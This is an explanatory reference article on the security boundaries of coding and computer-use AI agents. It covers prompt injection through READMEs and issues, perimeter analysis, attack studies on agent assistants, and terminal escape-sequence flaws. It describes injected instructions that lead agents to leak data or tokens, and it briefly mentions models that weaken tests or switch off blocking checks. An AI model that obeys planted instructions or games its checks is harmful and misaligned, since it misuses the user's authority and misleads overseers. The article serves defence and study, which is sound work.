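# Security boundaries of AI agents that operate terminals, operating systems and screens

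## How does an agent that uses a computer work, and what is a security boundary?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A tool is ordinary software that the model can request by name, for example to read a file or run a command. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work mainly through files and commands, while computer-use agents work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that command-line agents run with the same permissions as their user, so an agent can normally open every file and use every stored password that its user can.

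These agents also read material that other people wrote. Suppose a developer clones a repository (copies a project's folder and its history from a hosting site such as GitHub). One of the project's tests fails, and the developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The repository contains a README, a text file that introduces the project and explains how to install it. A stranger wrote it, and the developer has not read it.

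### From the README to the model and back to the screen

The harness is the program around the model. It builds the model's input, executes the tool calls and shows results to the user. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes it as the non-learned code that runs the agent's loop. On each pass, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far, receives a tool request, runs the tool and adds its output to the history. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on passes. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small research agent, Ark, whose whole loop takes only 18 lines.

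The model cannot open the README itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows an exchange from Codex that matches this step of the example. The model requests a shell command that prints the README, and the harness runs it and adds the file's text to the next input as the tool's output. Software then converts the input into one sequence of tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text. That sequence contains the stranger's sentences along with the developer's request and the harness's instructions.

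Text that enters the model's input stays there because the model keeps nothing between requests and the harness sends the history again each time. In Codex, every new input normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The harness condenses the history only when it grows too long. A sentence that entered the input on the second pass can therefore still influence a command on the fortieth.

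Now the model requests a command, say one that installs a package named in the README and then runs the tests. The harness may execute it at once or ask the developer first. Many harnesses ask only about actions outside a default scope, such as commands that are not on an approved list. To ask, the harness writes the command to a pseudo-terminal, the two-way channel in the operating system between a text terminal and the programs running in it. A terminal emulator, the program that draws the terminal in a window, reads the bytes at the other end and displays them as text. If the developer agrees, the harness passes the command to a shell, which interprets the command line and starts the programs it names. Their output returns to the harness, which adds it to the model's input and usually prints some of it in the same window. The terminal emulator treats certain byte sequences, called escape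 sequences, as commands, so text from the repository can control the terminal emulator as well as appear on the screen.

Even a narrow tool can have wide effects. Ark gives its model a handful of tools and no general shell, but one of those tools runs the project's test suite. The test suite is a program, written in this example by strangers, and it runs with whatever access the harness gives it. Developers who run tests by hand take the same risk, but *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that an agent removes the incidental pause before an install command, when a person might notice a misspelled package name.

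A computer-use agent runs the same loop with different tools. The harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model. The model returns an action, such as a click at given coordinates or a string to type. The harness passes the action to the operating system as a mouse or keyboard event, then captures the screen again. If asked to fix the failing test, the agent might open the README in a browser and receive a picture of the formatted page. Any program or website that can draw on that screen can put words into the model's input. A click is harder to check than a command because it specifies only a position, and its effect depends on what is at that position when the click arrives.

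### Prompt injection and borrowed authority

Prompt injection is text or an image, in material the agent reads, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) attributes this weakness to the fact that instructions and data reach the model in one stream of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Codex gives messages in its input a role, and Bolin lists the roles in order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. A role indicates how much weight the content should have, but it does not prevent the README's text from changing what the model requests next.

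READMEs are an awkward case because their purpose is to give instructions, and an agent that ignored all of them could not set up most projects. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 real README files with added instructions to leak private data, phrased to look like normal setup steps. One commercially deployed computer-use agent leaked the data in up to 85% of cases, and the results were consistent across five programming languages and three positions in the file.

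A later test gave much lower figures. Nakibly and Babo collected 43 attacks that people had posted in GitHub issues (public reports that anyone can file on a project) and pull requests (proposed changes to its code), and replayed them against five models with dummy tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast one, carried out eight of the 43 at least in part. Several of these attacks were crude imitations of system notices, whereas Kao and colleagues wrote theirs to blend in. The models were also newer, and each produced only a single response, so the test could not show whether an attack that needs several steps would work. We can't infer much from either rate about another agent with another harness. Together they suggest that newer models resist crude attacks better than plausible ones, but this remains a guess until someone runs both sets of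 attacks on the same models.

The damage from a successful injection depends on the agent's authority. In computer security, authority means the power to make a system do something, such as read a file, contact a server or change a record. The agent has the developer's authority, so when the model follows the README, the README's author can use that authority despite having none of their own on the developer's machine.

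This pattern is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information because the compiler was allowed to write there. Hardy concludes that the compiler acted for both the company and the user and had no way to keep their authority apart.

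Tymshare patched the system so that a program could state which of its two authorities it was using, and soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a resource and authorise its use. A user who cannot write to the billing file therefore has no capability to give the compiler that would let it write there. The compiler's programmers at least knew which file name came from the user. An agent is in a worse position, because a model's tool call normally carries no record of whether a sentence from the developer or one from the README led to it.

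### Boundaries and the reference monitor

A security boundary is a line between two parts of a system that data or authority may cross only under an enforced rule. Ark's harness sends a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with every request. The prompt instructs the model to treat the workspace (the folder the agent is meant to work in) as the only valid root for file paths. This instruction is guidance that the model might not follow. Code that blocks any path outside the workspace, whatever the model requests, would be a boundary.

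Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) build on this distinction in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the tools to system calls (programs' requests to the operating system), and the agent's runtime, roughly the harness, to the kernel, which decides whether to grant those requests. They place boundaries between outside messages and the agent, between what the model can reach and the agent's core, and between that core and the host's files. They found that in many current agents, the model, tool execution, memory and file access share one trust domain, with no lower layer to enforce the rules. Their evidence comes from OpenClaw and similar open-source assistants that accept third-party extensions. They exclude coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, so their comparison applies more safely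 to the developer's example than their findings do.

The standard test for an enforcing mechanism comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write and run arbitrary programs on it. Anderson's panel proposed the reference monitor: the system checks every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what it may do on its user's behalf. The mechanism that performs these checks must meet three requirements:

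- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, which broke the second requirement. If the operating system itself was treated as the checking mechanism, it broke the third, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse.

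An approval check inside a harness has similar weaknesses. If the agent can edit the harness's configuration file, it can tamper with the check. NVIDIA also notes that once a command has started another process, the application cannot see or control what that process does. The check therefore does not cover those later actions. The model cannot fill this gap by checking itself, because nobody can test its response to every possible input.

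Anderson also concluded that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Security engineers now use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software on which enforcement depends. Calling a component "trusted" here means only that a fault in it can break the system's security.

### Who or what can cause harm

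A threat model is a description of what a defence must withstand. For agents, it has to cover both an outsider who controls something the agent reads and an AI model that takes harmful actions without an outsider's involvement.

The outsider has no account on the developer's machine and cannot watch the agent at work. The outsider's control over the repository varies between papers. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), the attacker can change any file, through a pull request or a contributor's stolen account, but does not know the user's local environment. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, the attacker edits only documentation, so that the agent fetches a harmful or vulnerable package from elsewhere, and the repository holds no malicious code. The user does not have to ask for anything risky. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes test cases in which the user asks a computer-use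 agent to follow a README, and the README tells the agent to run a harmful script.

It is reasonable to assume that such an attacker knows how the agent works. Nine of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had read the project's workflow first. Attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks in four READMEs among those of two million popular repositories, and two of the four were copies of the other two in renamed repositories. This count is a lower bound because it leaves out instructions in plain view.

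The second threat comes from the model itself and can arise without a hostile README. The model may misread an error message and delete a folder of unsaved work. It may make a failing test pass by weakening the test, or switch off a check that blocks it. These requests come from inside the system with legitimate access, like those of Anderson's malicious user, against whom his panel concluded that a barrier around the system does not help. Pirch and colleagues likewise treat the model as completely untrusted and ask that protections hold even when an attacker has compromised it. A limit on which files and servers a command can reach works against both threats, while a filter that removes hostile text from the input can stop an outsider but does nothing about the model's own errors.

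### One file, two readers

A README is stored on disk as a sequence of bytes. A developer sees it through a renderer, such as GitHub's web page, an editor's preview or a terminal emulator, while a coding agent's model receives it as tokens. Each route drops or changes different parts of the file, so the developer and the model can receive different messages from it.

Nakibly and Babo describe a bug report on a Google project that looked ordinary on GitHub's page. Its raw text also contained an HTML comment, which web pages don't display, with an instruction for the project's own agent to expose an access token. "The maintainer and the agent read two different documents," they write. Invisible Unicode characters and text that matches the background colour have a similar effect. Whether text is hidden depends on the program that displays it. A terminal that prints the raw file shows the HTML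 comment in full, but acts on an escape sequence instead of displaying it.

Hidden text is mostly harmless. It appeared in 5.1% of the two million READMEs, largely as notes to human editors, commented-out passages and markers left by software. Some projects also use it to give agents rules or to coordinate their own agents. When the harness in the replay experiment removed HTML comments before the model read the text, no model carried out an attack. The same filter would delete every legitimate hidden instruction, so Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author.

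A computer-use agent that reads the README as an image sees something closer to what the developer sees. Even when both see the same text, a person can read an injected instruction and notice nothing wrong. In a small user study by Kao and colleagues, none of the 15 participants detected the injected instructions.

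## Which components belong to the agent's security perimeter?

An agent's security perimeter is the set of components whose failure would break a security claim, such as "the agent changes no file outside the workspace". Drawing the perimeter therefore requires stating the claim first. For example, a README passes through many programs between the disk and the developer's screen, and whether a fault in one of them matters depends on the claim.

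### A test with three questions

Three questions help to decide what belongs inside:

1. Does the component parse bytes that an outsider can influence?
2. What authority does it hold?
3. Which security claim fails if it misbehaves?

A component belongs to the security perimeter if its misbehaviour would make a security claim about the agent false. Misbehaviour includes ordinary bugs, obedience to hostile input and actions that a bad setting permits. Faults are easier to trigger in components that process outside data and do more damage in components with more authority, so these are the components to examine first.

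The perimeter for the claim that the agent changes no file outside the workspace depends on where paths are checked. If only the harness's file-writing tool checks them, the model can use the shell to write a file that the tool would refuse, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed with Google's Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default*. The claim then depends on the shell, every tool that can write files and the model's choices, so all of these are inside the perimeter. If the kernel blocks such writes for every process that the agent starts, no request from the model can break the claim. The model and the system prompt are then outside the perimeter, which still includes the kernel, the rules it applies and any helper program that starts outside those rules.

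The table below applies the test to fifteen components. The analysis is this reference's own, and individual products will differ. It assumes the agent runs with the developer's rights and no sandbox, the case where most components matter.

A tool server is a separate program that offers the agent extra tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Git, which records a project's history, can start helper programs without a request from the user, and so can code editors. One example is a hook, a command that runs whenever a specific event occurs. The display server combines all windows into one screen image and delivers clicks to the windows. The screenshot scaler shrinks that image to a size the model accepts, and the output renderer turns the model's answer into formatted text.

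| Component | Bytes an outsider can influence | Authority | Claim that fails if it misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | READMEs, tool output, screenshots | None of its own; the harness acts on its requests | "The agent does only what the user asked" |
| System prompt | Project instruction files, if the harness adds them | None; it guides the model | Any rule that exists only as prompt text |
| Harness | Tool output, model requests, project settings | All the user's rights | Every claim that rests on a check in the harness |
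| Tool servers | Replies from websites and online services | The user's rights, plus logins to those services | "Every tool obeys the same limits" |
| Shell | Commands that the model wrote after reading outside text | All the user's rights | "The agent writes only in the workspace" |
| Environment variables | Values from project set-up scripts | They select programs and often contain keys | "The approved program is the one that runs" |
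| Terminal emulator | Escape sequences in program output | Control of the window and its input | "The user sees what the program printed" |
| Git and editor helpers | Repository settings, hooks, project files | All the user's rights | "Only approved commands run" |
| Kernel | Requests from any program the agent runs | Everything on the machine | Every claim that rests on file permissions or a sandbox |
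| Display server | Window contents from any program | Control of what appears and where clicks go | "The click reaches the button in the screenshot" |
| Screenshot scaler | Pixels from any page or window | None beyond the image | "The model sees what the user sees" |
| Output renderer | Model answers that repeat outside text | Network access, if it loads images or links | "Data leaves only through approved tools" |
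| Approval prompt | Commands and file names that the model chose | Release of a blocked action | "The user agreed to what happened" |
| Transcript | Tool output and model text | Influence on the model when a session resumes | "The record shows what the agent did" |
| Credentials | Normally none | Every account they open | "Damage stays on this machine" |

Environment variables may be the least obvious component of the security perimeter. They are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. One of them, PATH, lists the folders where the shell looks for a program by name. Pirch and colleagues warn that a skill (an add-on that gives an agent new abilities) could change PATH so that the shell runs another program in place of a trusted tool. Starting the tool by its full file path avoids the lookup, according to course slides from UT Austin.

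Other variables contain keys for online services. Under all three harnesses that Li and colleagues tested, one process could read the variables of another process run by the same user. Before running a command, Gemini CLI removes variables that look like credentials, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents. Gemini CLI identifies these variables mainly by patterns in their names, so it would probably miss a secret with an unremarkable name. Removing a variable also doesn't protect copies of the key in other processes.

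NVIDIA notes that hooks and the commands that start tool servers often run outside the sandbox, while the files that define them may be in the workspace, where the agent can write. A permitted file change can therefore lead to a command running outside the sandbox. For this reason, NVIDIA says the agent should not be able to change these files, even with the user's approval. A tool server can also influence the model directly, because its tool descriptions become part of the model's input.

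The transcript is the harness's saved record of a session. An agent's tools can often edit it, unlike an operating system's audit log, which the kernel writes. The harness reloads the transcript when a session resumes, so a false entry can mislead the model as well as an investigator.

Credentials are easier to move out of the agent's reach. A small program outside the sandbox can hold a key and add it to approved requests on their way out. This prevents the agent from copying the key, but the agent can still use or misuse the account for as long as the program accepts its requests.

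The authority behind an action is harder to see on a screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the action the model selects from the permission the system exercises. A simple click may confirm a deletion with the full rights of whichever account is open in that window.

### Where others draw the line

Published designs draw the perimeter in different places, largely because they protect different things. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats the agent as the adversary, whatever made it hostile. Its south boundary separates the sandbox from the host computer and protects the host's running software and the files that the user has not shared. Its north boundary separates the sandbox from all other machines and protects shared data from theft and outsiders from attack.

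This division makes it easy to see when a product protects the host but lets data leave, or the reverse. It is less useful for the shared project folder, where the agent can still edit or destroy anything. Terminal output also crosses the south boundary on its way to the developer, but Prasakis's goals for that boundary do not include what the developer sees.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, draws a narrower perimeter. Its guidance concentrates on network connections, file access and configuration files, and leaves users to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. That scope is reasonable for advice about sandboxes. However, the team also recommends that users approve exceptional actions one at a time, and a user can judge a connection only if the approval prompt shows its real destination. If manipulated output can change what the prompt shows, that output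 belongs inside the perimeter for every action that needs approval.

The designs differ most on the harness. Pirch and colleagues compare it to a kernel, so the user has to trust it at each of their three boundaries: network, kernel and file system.

OpenShell, an NVIDIA runtime for other developers' agents, trusts the harness much less. According to *Airlock* (2026), the harness runs in a sandbox as the child of a small broker process that has no special rights. The broker intercepts every network call and forwards it to a supervisor in a separate environment, such as another container (an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel). The supervisor checks the connection against the user's policy, adds any credentials and opens the connection itself. A compromised harness can still ruin the work in its sandbox, but it cannot give itself access to a new network destination.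 Microsoft also wants protection below the agent, and argues in a blog post reported in InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) that containment and identity have to be part of the operating system.

OpenShell comes closer to Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, because the agent cannot reach the component that makes access decisions. A harness is poorly suited to that role because it changes often and handles hostile text on every pass. But a supervisor that allows or blocks connections has little information about their purpose, so it could let the agent post private source code to a permitted site.

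### How four agents held up

Pirch and colleagues tested their version of the perimeter on four open-source assistants, each the most popular of its type on GitHub in May 2026. OpenClaw runs on its user's computer and takes requests through chat services. IronClaw is a reimplementation of OpenClaw designed mainly for security. Nanobot is designed to keep the amount of code small. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a container and adds its own controls.

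The attacker in the study either supplies a skill or is a peer, someone allowed to send the agent messages. The attacker knows the source code and the default settings but has no direct access to the host or its files. The study treats the model as untrusted and excludes attacks on the web management page and on pairing, the procedure by which an agent accepts a new peer.

Eleven of the 16 attacks come from a peer, who usually just asks the agent for something it should refuse. These attacks test whether one user of a shared assistant can harm another user or the owner, which is quite different from the situation of a developer working alone on a stranger's repository.

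Before the attacks, the researchers looked for agent versions of nine operating-system protections:

| Operating-system protection | Version for an agent | What the four agents had |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface to hardware | Narrow tools with checked arguments | NemoClaw limits file paths and hides credentials, but skills can still add or redirect tools |
| Process isolation | Separate context for each tool call and user | Nothing deliberate in any of the four |
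| Sandboxing | Limits on files, network and environment | NemoClaw encloses the whole agent and IronClaw only tools it calls directly; Nanobot and OpenClaw have none by default |
| Application permissions | Declared permissions for each skill | Limited; IronClaw has four broad permissions |
| Network filtering | One egress rule for all channels | NemoClaw filters the whole agent; IronClaw limits the addresses its tools can reach |
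| Safer programming languages | Core code that avoids common memory errors | IronClaw's core is in Rust, a language with this property |
| Small trusted core | Few functions in the privileged part | Nanobot's core loop has under 6,000 lines |
| Protected logs | Records that skills cannot alter | Mostly simple files that skills or tools can overwrite |
| Data execution prevention | Separation of instructions from data | No reliable method exists; IronClaw tries to detect injections |

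For the attacks, each agent ran in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel), which the researchers restored to a clean state before every test. Probes in the kernel recorded what the agent and its child processes did, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three trials, so the results show which attacks can work but not how often they do. All four agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights are public.

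The next table counts the successful attacks. Where an attack did not apply to an agent, the cell also gives the number that did.

| Group of attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface (2) | 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users, skills and memory (5) | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
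| Logging (2) | 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 |
| Total (16) | 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 |

OpenClaw failed every test, although it has a published threat model and some policy checks. One of its audit checks recognised a dangerous function call in only one of the valid layouts. IronClaw's total is low partly because four of the attacks did not apply to it. The researchers switched on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation recommends, so its zero for sandboxing does not describe a default installation.

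The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw's code. NemoClaw's controls stopped five attacks that worked when OpenClaw ran without them: changes to the agent's code, changes to its configuration, theft of secrets from the environment, theft of stored credentials, and requests to arbitrary web addresses. They stopped none of the five attacks on isolation between users, skills and memory, because everything those attacks needed was inside the container. The two agents used different chat services, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

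Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, a peer obtained a secret that another user had given to the agent. In the other, a peer made the agent send an unsolicited message to someone else.

Known operating-system techniques address many of these failures. Sandboxes stopped credential theft in all three agents that used one. Network filtering stopped arbitrary web requests in NemoClaw, which applies it to the whole agent, but the same attack succeeded against IronClaw, which applies it only to its tools. Linux can mark a log file as append-only, so programs can add lines but not change old ones. A separate session store and workspace for each peer should prevent theft between users, and a fixed register of tools should keep a skill from replacing a trusted tool. Pirch and colleagues do not report repeating the attacks with these last three measures in place, so their effect is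 a prediction. None of the techniques makes the model separate instructions from data.

Pirch and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents' design, not the choice of model. Their additional runs support this for IronClaw, where six of the seven successful attacks still worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only five of 16 did against OpenClaw. The attack closest to the README example, an instruction inside a file that the agent reads, failed against OpenClaw with all three other models tested. To save money, the researchers did not reword the failed OpenClaw attacks for the new models, so an attacker who adapts might do better. A stronger model seems to block many of the attacks that a weak design allows, but nobody can rely on it as a security boundary.

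### Where the operating-system analogy stops helping

The analogy between agents and computers is useful as a source of checklists. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, looked for each in current agents and found more than half missing. But authors disagree about which parts correspond. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as a user and its input as memory, while Li and colleagues treat the two together as the processor. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) compares the input to the memory of a single process, shared by sources with different levels of trust. The disagreement matters little for the main recommendation, since the Pirch and Li groups both conclude that enforcement has to happen outside the model.

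The analogy is weaker for isolating one text from another, which operating systems do for programs by relying on hardware. CyBOK's *Operating Systems & Virtualisation Security* (2021), part of a reference work on computer security, explains that programs are hard to shield from each other on a processor without privilege levels or separate address spaces, although a programming language can sometimes provide the protection instead. A model has no equivalent of either the hardware or the language protection. No one can mark a sentence as data and be certain that the model will not follow it, in the way that a processor can refuse to execute memory marked as data. For this reason, Pirch and colleagues recommend recording where each piece of text came from and checking tool calls outside the model.

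Permissions also do not capture what the user wants. A kernel checks which account made a request, not its purpose, so it lets users delete their own files. On a shared computer, this check protects everyone else from an untrusted user, who has a separate account with few rights. A coding agent, however, works in the developer's account on the developer's files, so the kernel allows harmful deletions as well as useful ones.

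Li and colleagues list five problems for which no operating-system defence carries over directly:

- The agent writes its own audit log.
- A resumed session trusts whatever it loads.
- The agent has no trusted clock.
- Errors arrive as ordinary text, which can influence the agent's next action.
- Tokens cost money, so an attack that exhausts them also causes a financial loss.

Not all of these are limits of the analogy. A harness could keep the log where the agent's tools cannot write, as Li and colleagues propose, and it could verify saved sessions before loading them. Metered use is not new, since Tymshare was already selling time on shared computers. Error text is harder to deal with because a coding agent needs the full message to repair a program. Replacing every message with a fixed code would remove the risk, but also the information the agent needs.

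Pirch and colleagues put the model in the place of the user, so the human who gives the task and reads the result has no counterpart in their mapping. It covers tools, skills, memory, files, network and scheduling, but not the terminal emulator, the output renderer or the approval prompt. Li and colleagues exclude browser and computer-use agents from their mapping, and expect control of a graphical desktop to add mechanisms to it. A developer who used either mapping as a checklist would have to add the components that determine what a person sees and approves.

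## Can a terminal safely display text that an attacker may have written?

The terminal emulator affects what a developer sees and approves, and it may display text from anyone whose files or web pages the agent opens. Displaying that text is safe only if a program first removes its control codes or makes them harmless. Otherwise the codes can hide or replace words on the screen. In some terminal emulators, they have also let a file, a web request or an entry in a project's history run commands on the reader's computer.

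### How a terminal emulator reads text

Most terminal emulators imitate the VT100, a screen and keyboard that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1978, or one of its successors. The computer sent both text and commands, such as "move the cursor to row 20", over one line, so the terminal needed a way to tell them apart. The escape character, number 27 in ASCII, marks the start of a command.

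A terminal emulator reads incoming text one character at a time. It draws each ordinary character at the cursor and moves the cursor one place to the right. A few control characters take effect at once. A newline moves the cursor down, a carriage return moves it to the start of the line, and a backspace moves it one place to the left. When an escape character arrives, the terminal emulator stops drawing and reads the characters that follow as a command.

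The next character shows what kind of command follows. An opening square bracket starts a control sequence (CSI), which usually contains numbers followed by a letter that names the action. In `ESC[31m`, where ESC stands for the escape character, the `m` sets a text style and 31 means red. A closing square bracket starts an operating system command (OSC), which contains text such as a window title or a link address and ends with a special terminator. The letter P starts a device control string (DCS), used for longer requests. The terminal emulator carries out the command after receiving its last character, then returns to drawing.

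The main families all have everyday uses:

| Family | Ordinary use | What hostile text can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and style | Highlight errors | Hide words by matching the background |
| Cursor movement and erasing | Progress bars, full-screen editors | Overwrite or remove earlier text |
| Window title | Show the current folder | Display a false label, or store words for a later query |
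| Hyperlinks | Make a file name or web address clickable | Show one address and open another |
| Clipboard writes | Copy text from a remote computer | Replace what the user pastes next |
| Queries | Find the cursor position or a colour | Put a reply into the user's input |

*Déjà vu* (Leadbeater, 2024) traces the security problems of terminals to in-band signalling, the sending of commands and data through the same channel. The stream doesn't record whether an escape sequence came from the harness, a test program or a README. Prompt injection exploits a similar weakness in language models, but the terminal's version is easier to deal with because escape sequences follow a fixed grammar, so a filter can find them.

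### Text that misleads the reader

Text can mislead a reader even without an escape sequence. In *Terminally Owned*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference in 2023, Leadbeater displayed a script that looked harmless in a terminal but did something else when run. The script contained backspaces, so the terminal emulator drew a harmless word over the real one, while the shell read the characters in their original order.

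Escape sequences give an attacker more control over the screen. MITRE's *CWE-150*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that these sequences can move the cursor anywhere, clear the screen and produce fake prompts. Their effects can also continue after the text ends. If a hostile file sets a colour and does not reset it, the harness's next message may appear in that colour.

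Displayed text can also have effects outside the terminal window. It can change the clipboard, which the user will not see until they paste. Apple's Terminal accepts a sequence that specifies the current folder, and if the sequence includes a computer's name, Terminal may look that name up on the internet. An attacker who runs the server that answers the lookup can receive a little data in the name, without the user clicking anything.

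### Replies that arrive as typing

Some sequences request information from the terminal emulator. For example, a full-screen editor may print one to find out where the cursor is. The terminal emulator writes the reply to the input side of the pseudo-terminal, where the user's keystrokes also go, and the editor, which is waiting for the reply, reads it.

A README can contain the same query. A program that only prints the file doesn't read the terminal's answer, so the shell later reads it as the start of the next command. If the answer is a cursor position, it adds only a few stray characters. The danger is greater if the attacker can choose the words in the answer. If the answer can also include a newline, or another key that makes the shell run the line, displaying the text is enough to run a command, which Leadbeater calls a "full echoback". Otherwise, the attacker still has to get the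 user to press Enter.

Stray replies are common. Solar Designer's *terminal emulators' processing of escape sequences* (2017) describes a script that printed large numbers of unusual sequences to several terminal emulators. Some crashed, including rxvt, which failed while processing a request to scroll text. Several of those that survived left fragments of replies on the shell's command line, although no command ran by itself. The crashes are a separate problem, because a terminal emulator also parses outside data, and an ordinary programming error in it can be exploitable.

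### One flaw, many terminal emulators

*Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (Moore, 2003) described an attack that combined two documented terminal features, one that sets the window's title and one that reports it back. Hostile text could set the title to a shell command and then request a report, which the shell received as typed input. The report contained no newline, so the user still had to press Enter to run the command. The flaw in xterm, a widely used terminal emulator for Unix systems, is listed as CVE-2003-0063 in CVE, a public catalog of known software flaws.

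Moore wrote that the paper covered few true bugs, because developers had deliberately implemented and documented nearly all of these features. The problem keeps returning partly because a feature that sends information back to a program looks useful, and a developer can follow its specification exactly and still create the flaw. Most terminal emulators now disable title reports by default or leave them out.

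The next version of the flaw, CVE-2008-2383, came from a different query, which programs use to read one of a terminal emulator's current settings. When xterm received an invalid query of this kind, its reply included the text of the query, including any control characters. An attacker could therefore choose the whole reply, and the user did not need to press a key.

The developers of xterm fixed the program but not its documentation. According to G-Research's *The Terminal Escapes* (2023), developers of several other terminal emulators then reimplemented the flaw from that documentation. iTerm2's release notes list support for the query as new in version 3.4.0. Leadbeater later found the flaw in iTerm2 (CVE-2022-45872), mintty and SwiftTerm.

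His audit for G-Research, a quantitative research firm, led to ten CVE numbers for flaws that could let an attacker run code. He also found the 2003 title flaw in ConEmu, SwiftTerm and WezTerm. ConEmu's version was worse than the original because its reply could include a newline.

Two of the audit's examples are close to what coding agents do every day. In one, a developer used Git for Windows to view the history of a hostile repository, and text in that history ran a command. Git's own code was not at fault. The attack combined flaws in two programs that Git for Windows installed by default, mintty and the program that shows long output page by page. In the other, a developer ran Python's simple web server in iTerm2. The server printed each request without neutralising control characters, so one request from an attacker could stop the server and run commands in the developer's shell.

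Ghostty, a new terminal emulator, reached version 1.0 on 26 December 2024 with title reports switched on. Leadbeater tested it straight away and found a variant of Moore's flaw (CVE-2024-56803). It could run a command without further help if the user's shell was in vi mode, a setting in which some keys edit the line instead of adding letters. The reply began with an escape character, which switches a shell in vi mode to editing commands, so the shell could treat the rest of the reply as keystrokes. Some versions of Zsh, a common shell, choose vi mode automatically if the user's preferred editor has "vi" in its name. Ghostty 1.0.1 fixed the flaw by disabling title reports by default.

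### When displaying a README could run code

The most recent case, CVE-2026-41253, is also the closest to the README example. iTerm2, a terminal emulator for the Mac, has a feature for working on remote computers over SSH, a protocol for encrypted logins. The feature uses a helper script on the remote computer, which exchanges escape sequences with iTerm2 through the ordinary terminal stream. In *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2*, Nguyen (2026) reports that iTerm2 accepted the helper's messages from any text it displayed, including a file on the user's own disk. A README could therefore imitate the helper, and iTerm2 would send its replies to the local shell, which treated them as commands.

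The attack required more than displaying the README. The user's current folder also had to contain a malicious file with a particular kind of name, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. OSV's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, rates the severity as medium, at 6.9 out of 10, and describes the attack as complex. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) records the judgment of the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers could not automate the attack but would gain total control if it succeeded. The extra condition gives little protection to a developer who clones strangers' repositories, because one repository can supply both files and people often read a project's README from inside its folder.

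Versions up to 3.6.9 have the flaw. Nguyen's company, Calif, found it with OpenAI's Codex and reported it on 30 March 2026, and iTerm2's source code contained a fix the next day. The first stable release to include the fix appears to be 3.6.10 of 20 April, according to VPN Central's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution*. Users of the stable version were thus exposed for about three weeks while anyone could read the fix. During that time, Calif rebuilt a working attack from the fix alone. By October, iTerm2 (2026) had reached version 3.7.4, so anyone who installs updates has the fix.

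### How agents bring control codes to the terminal

Command output passes through the harness first, so the harness can filter text that would go straight to the terminal window if a person ran the command. But the harness also displays text from new sources, including the model's answers and the names that tool servers give their tools.

The model itself can produce control codes. Leon Derczynski reported this in November 2024, and Johann Rehberger published further demonstrations within about two weeks in Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*. Rehberger wrote a small program that asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise a file and printed the answer. Instructions in the file made the model output codes that caused the terminal to beep and show flashing, coloured text. Other demonstrations wrote to the clipboard and created a link containing data from the model's input. Some took several tries,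 but the method was more reliable when the model copied control characters from its input or ran code to create them.

These demonstrations used 2024 models and a program that Rehberger wrote for the purpose, so they do not measure how often current agents fail. They show that a harness has to treat the model's answer like any other outside text, because a README with no control codes can still lead to an answer that contains them.

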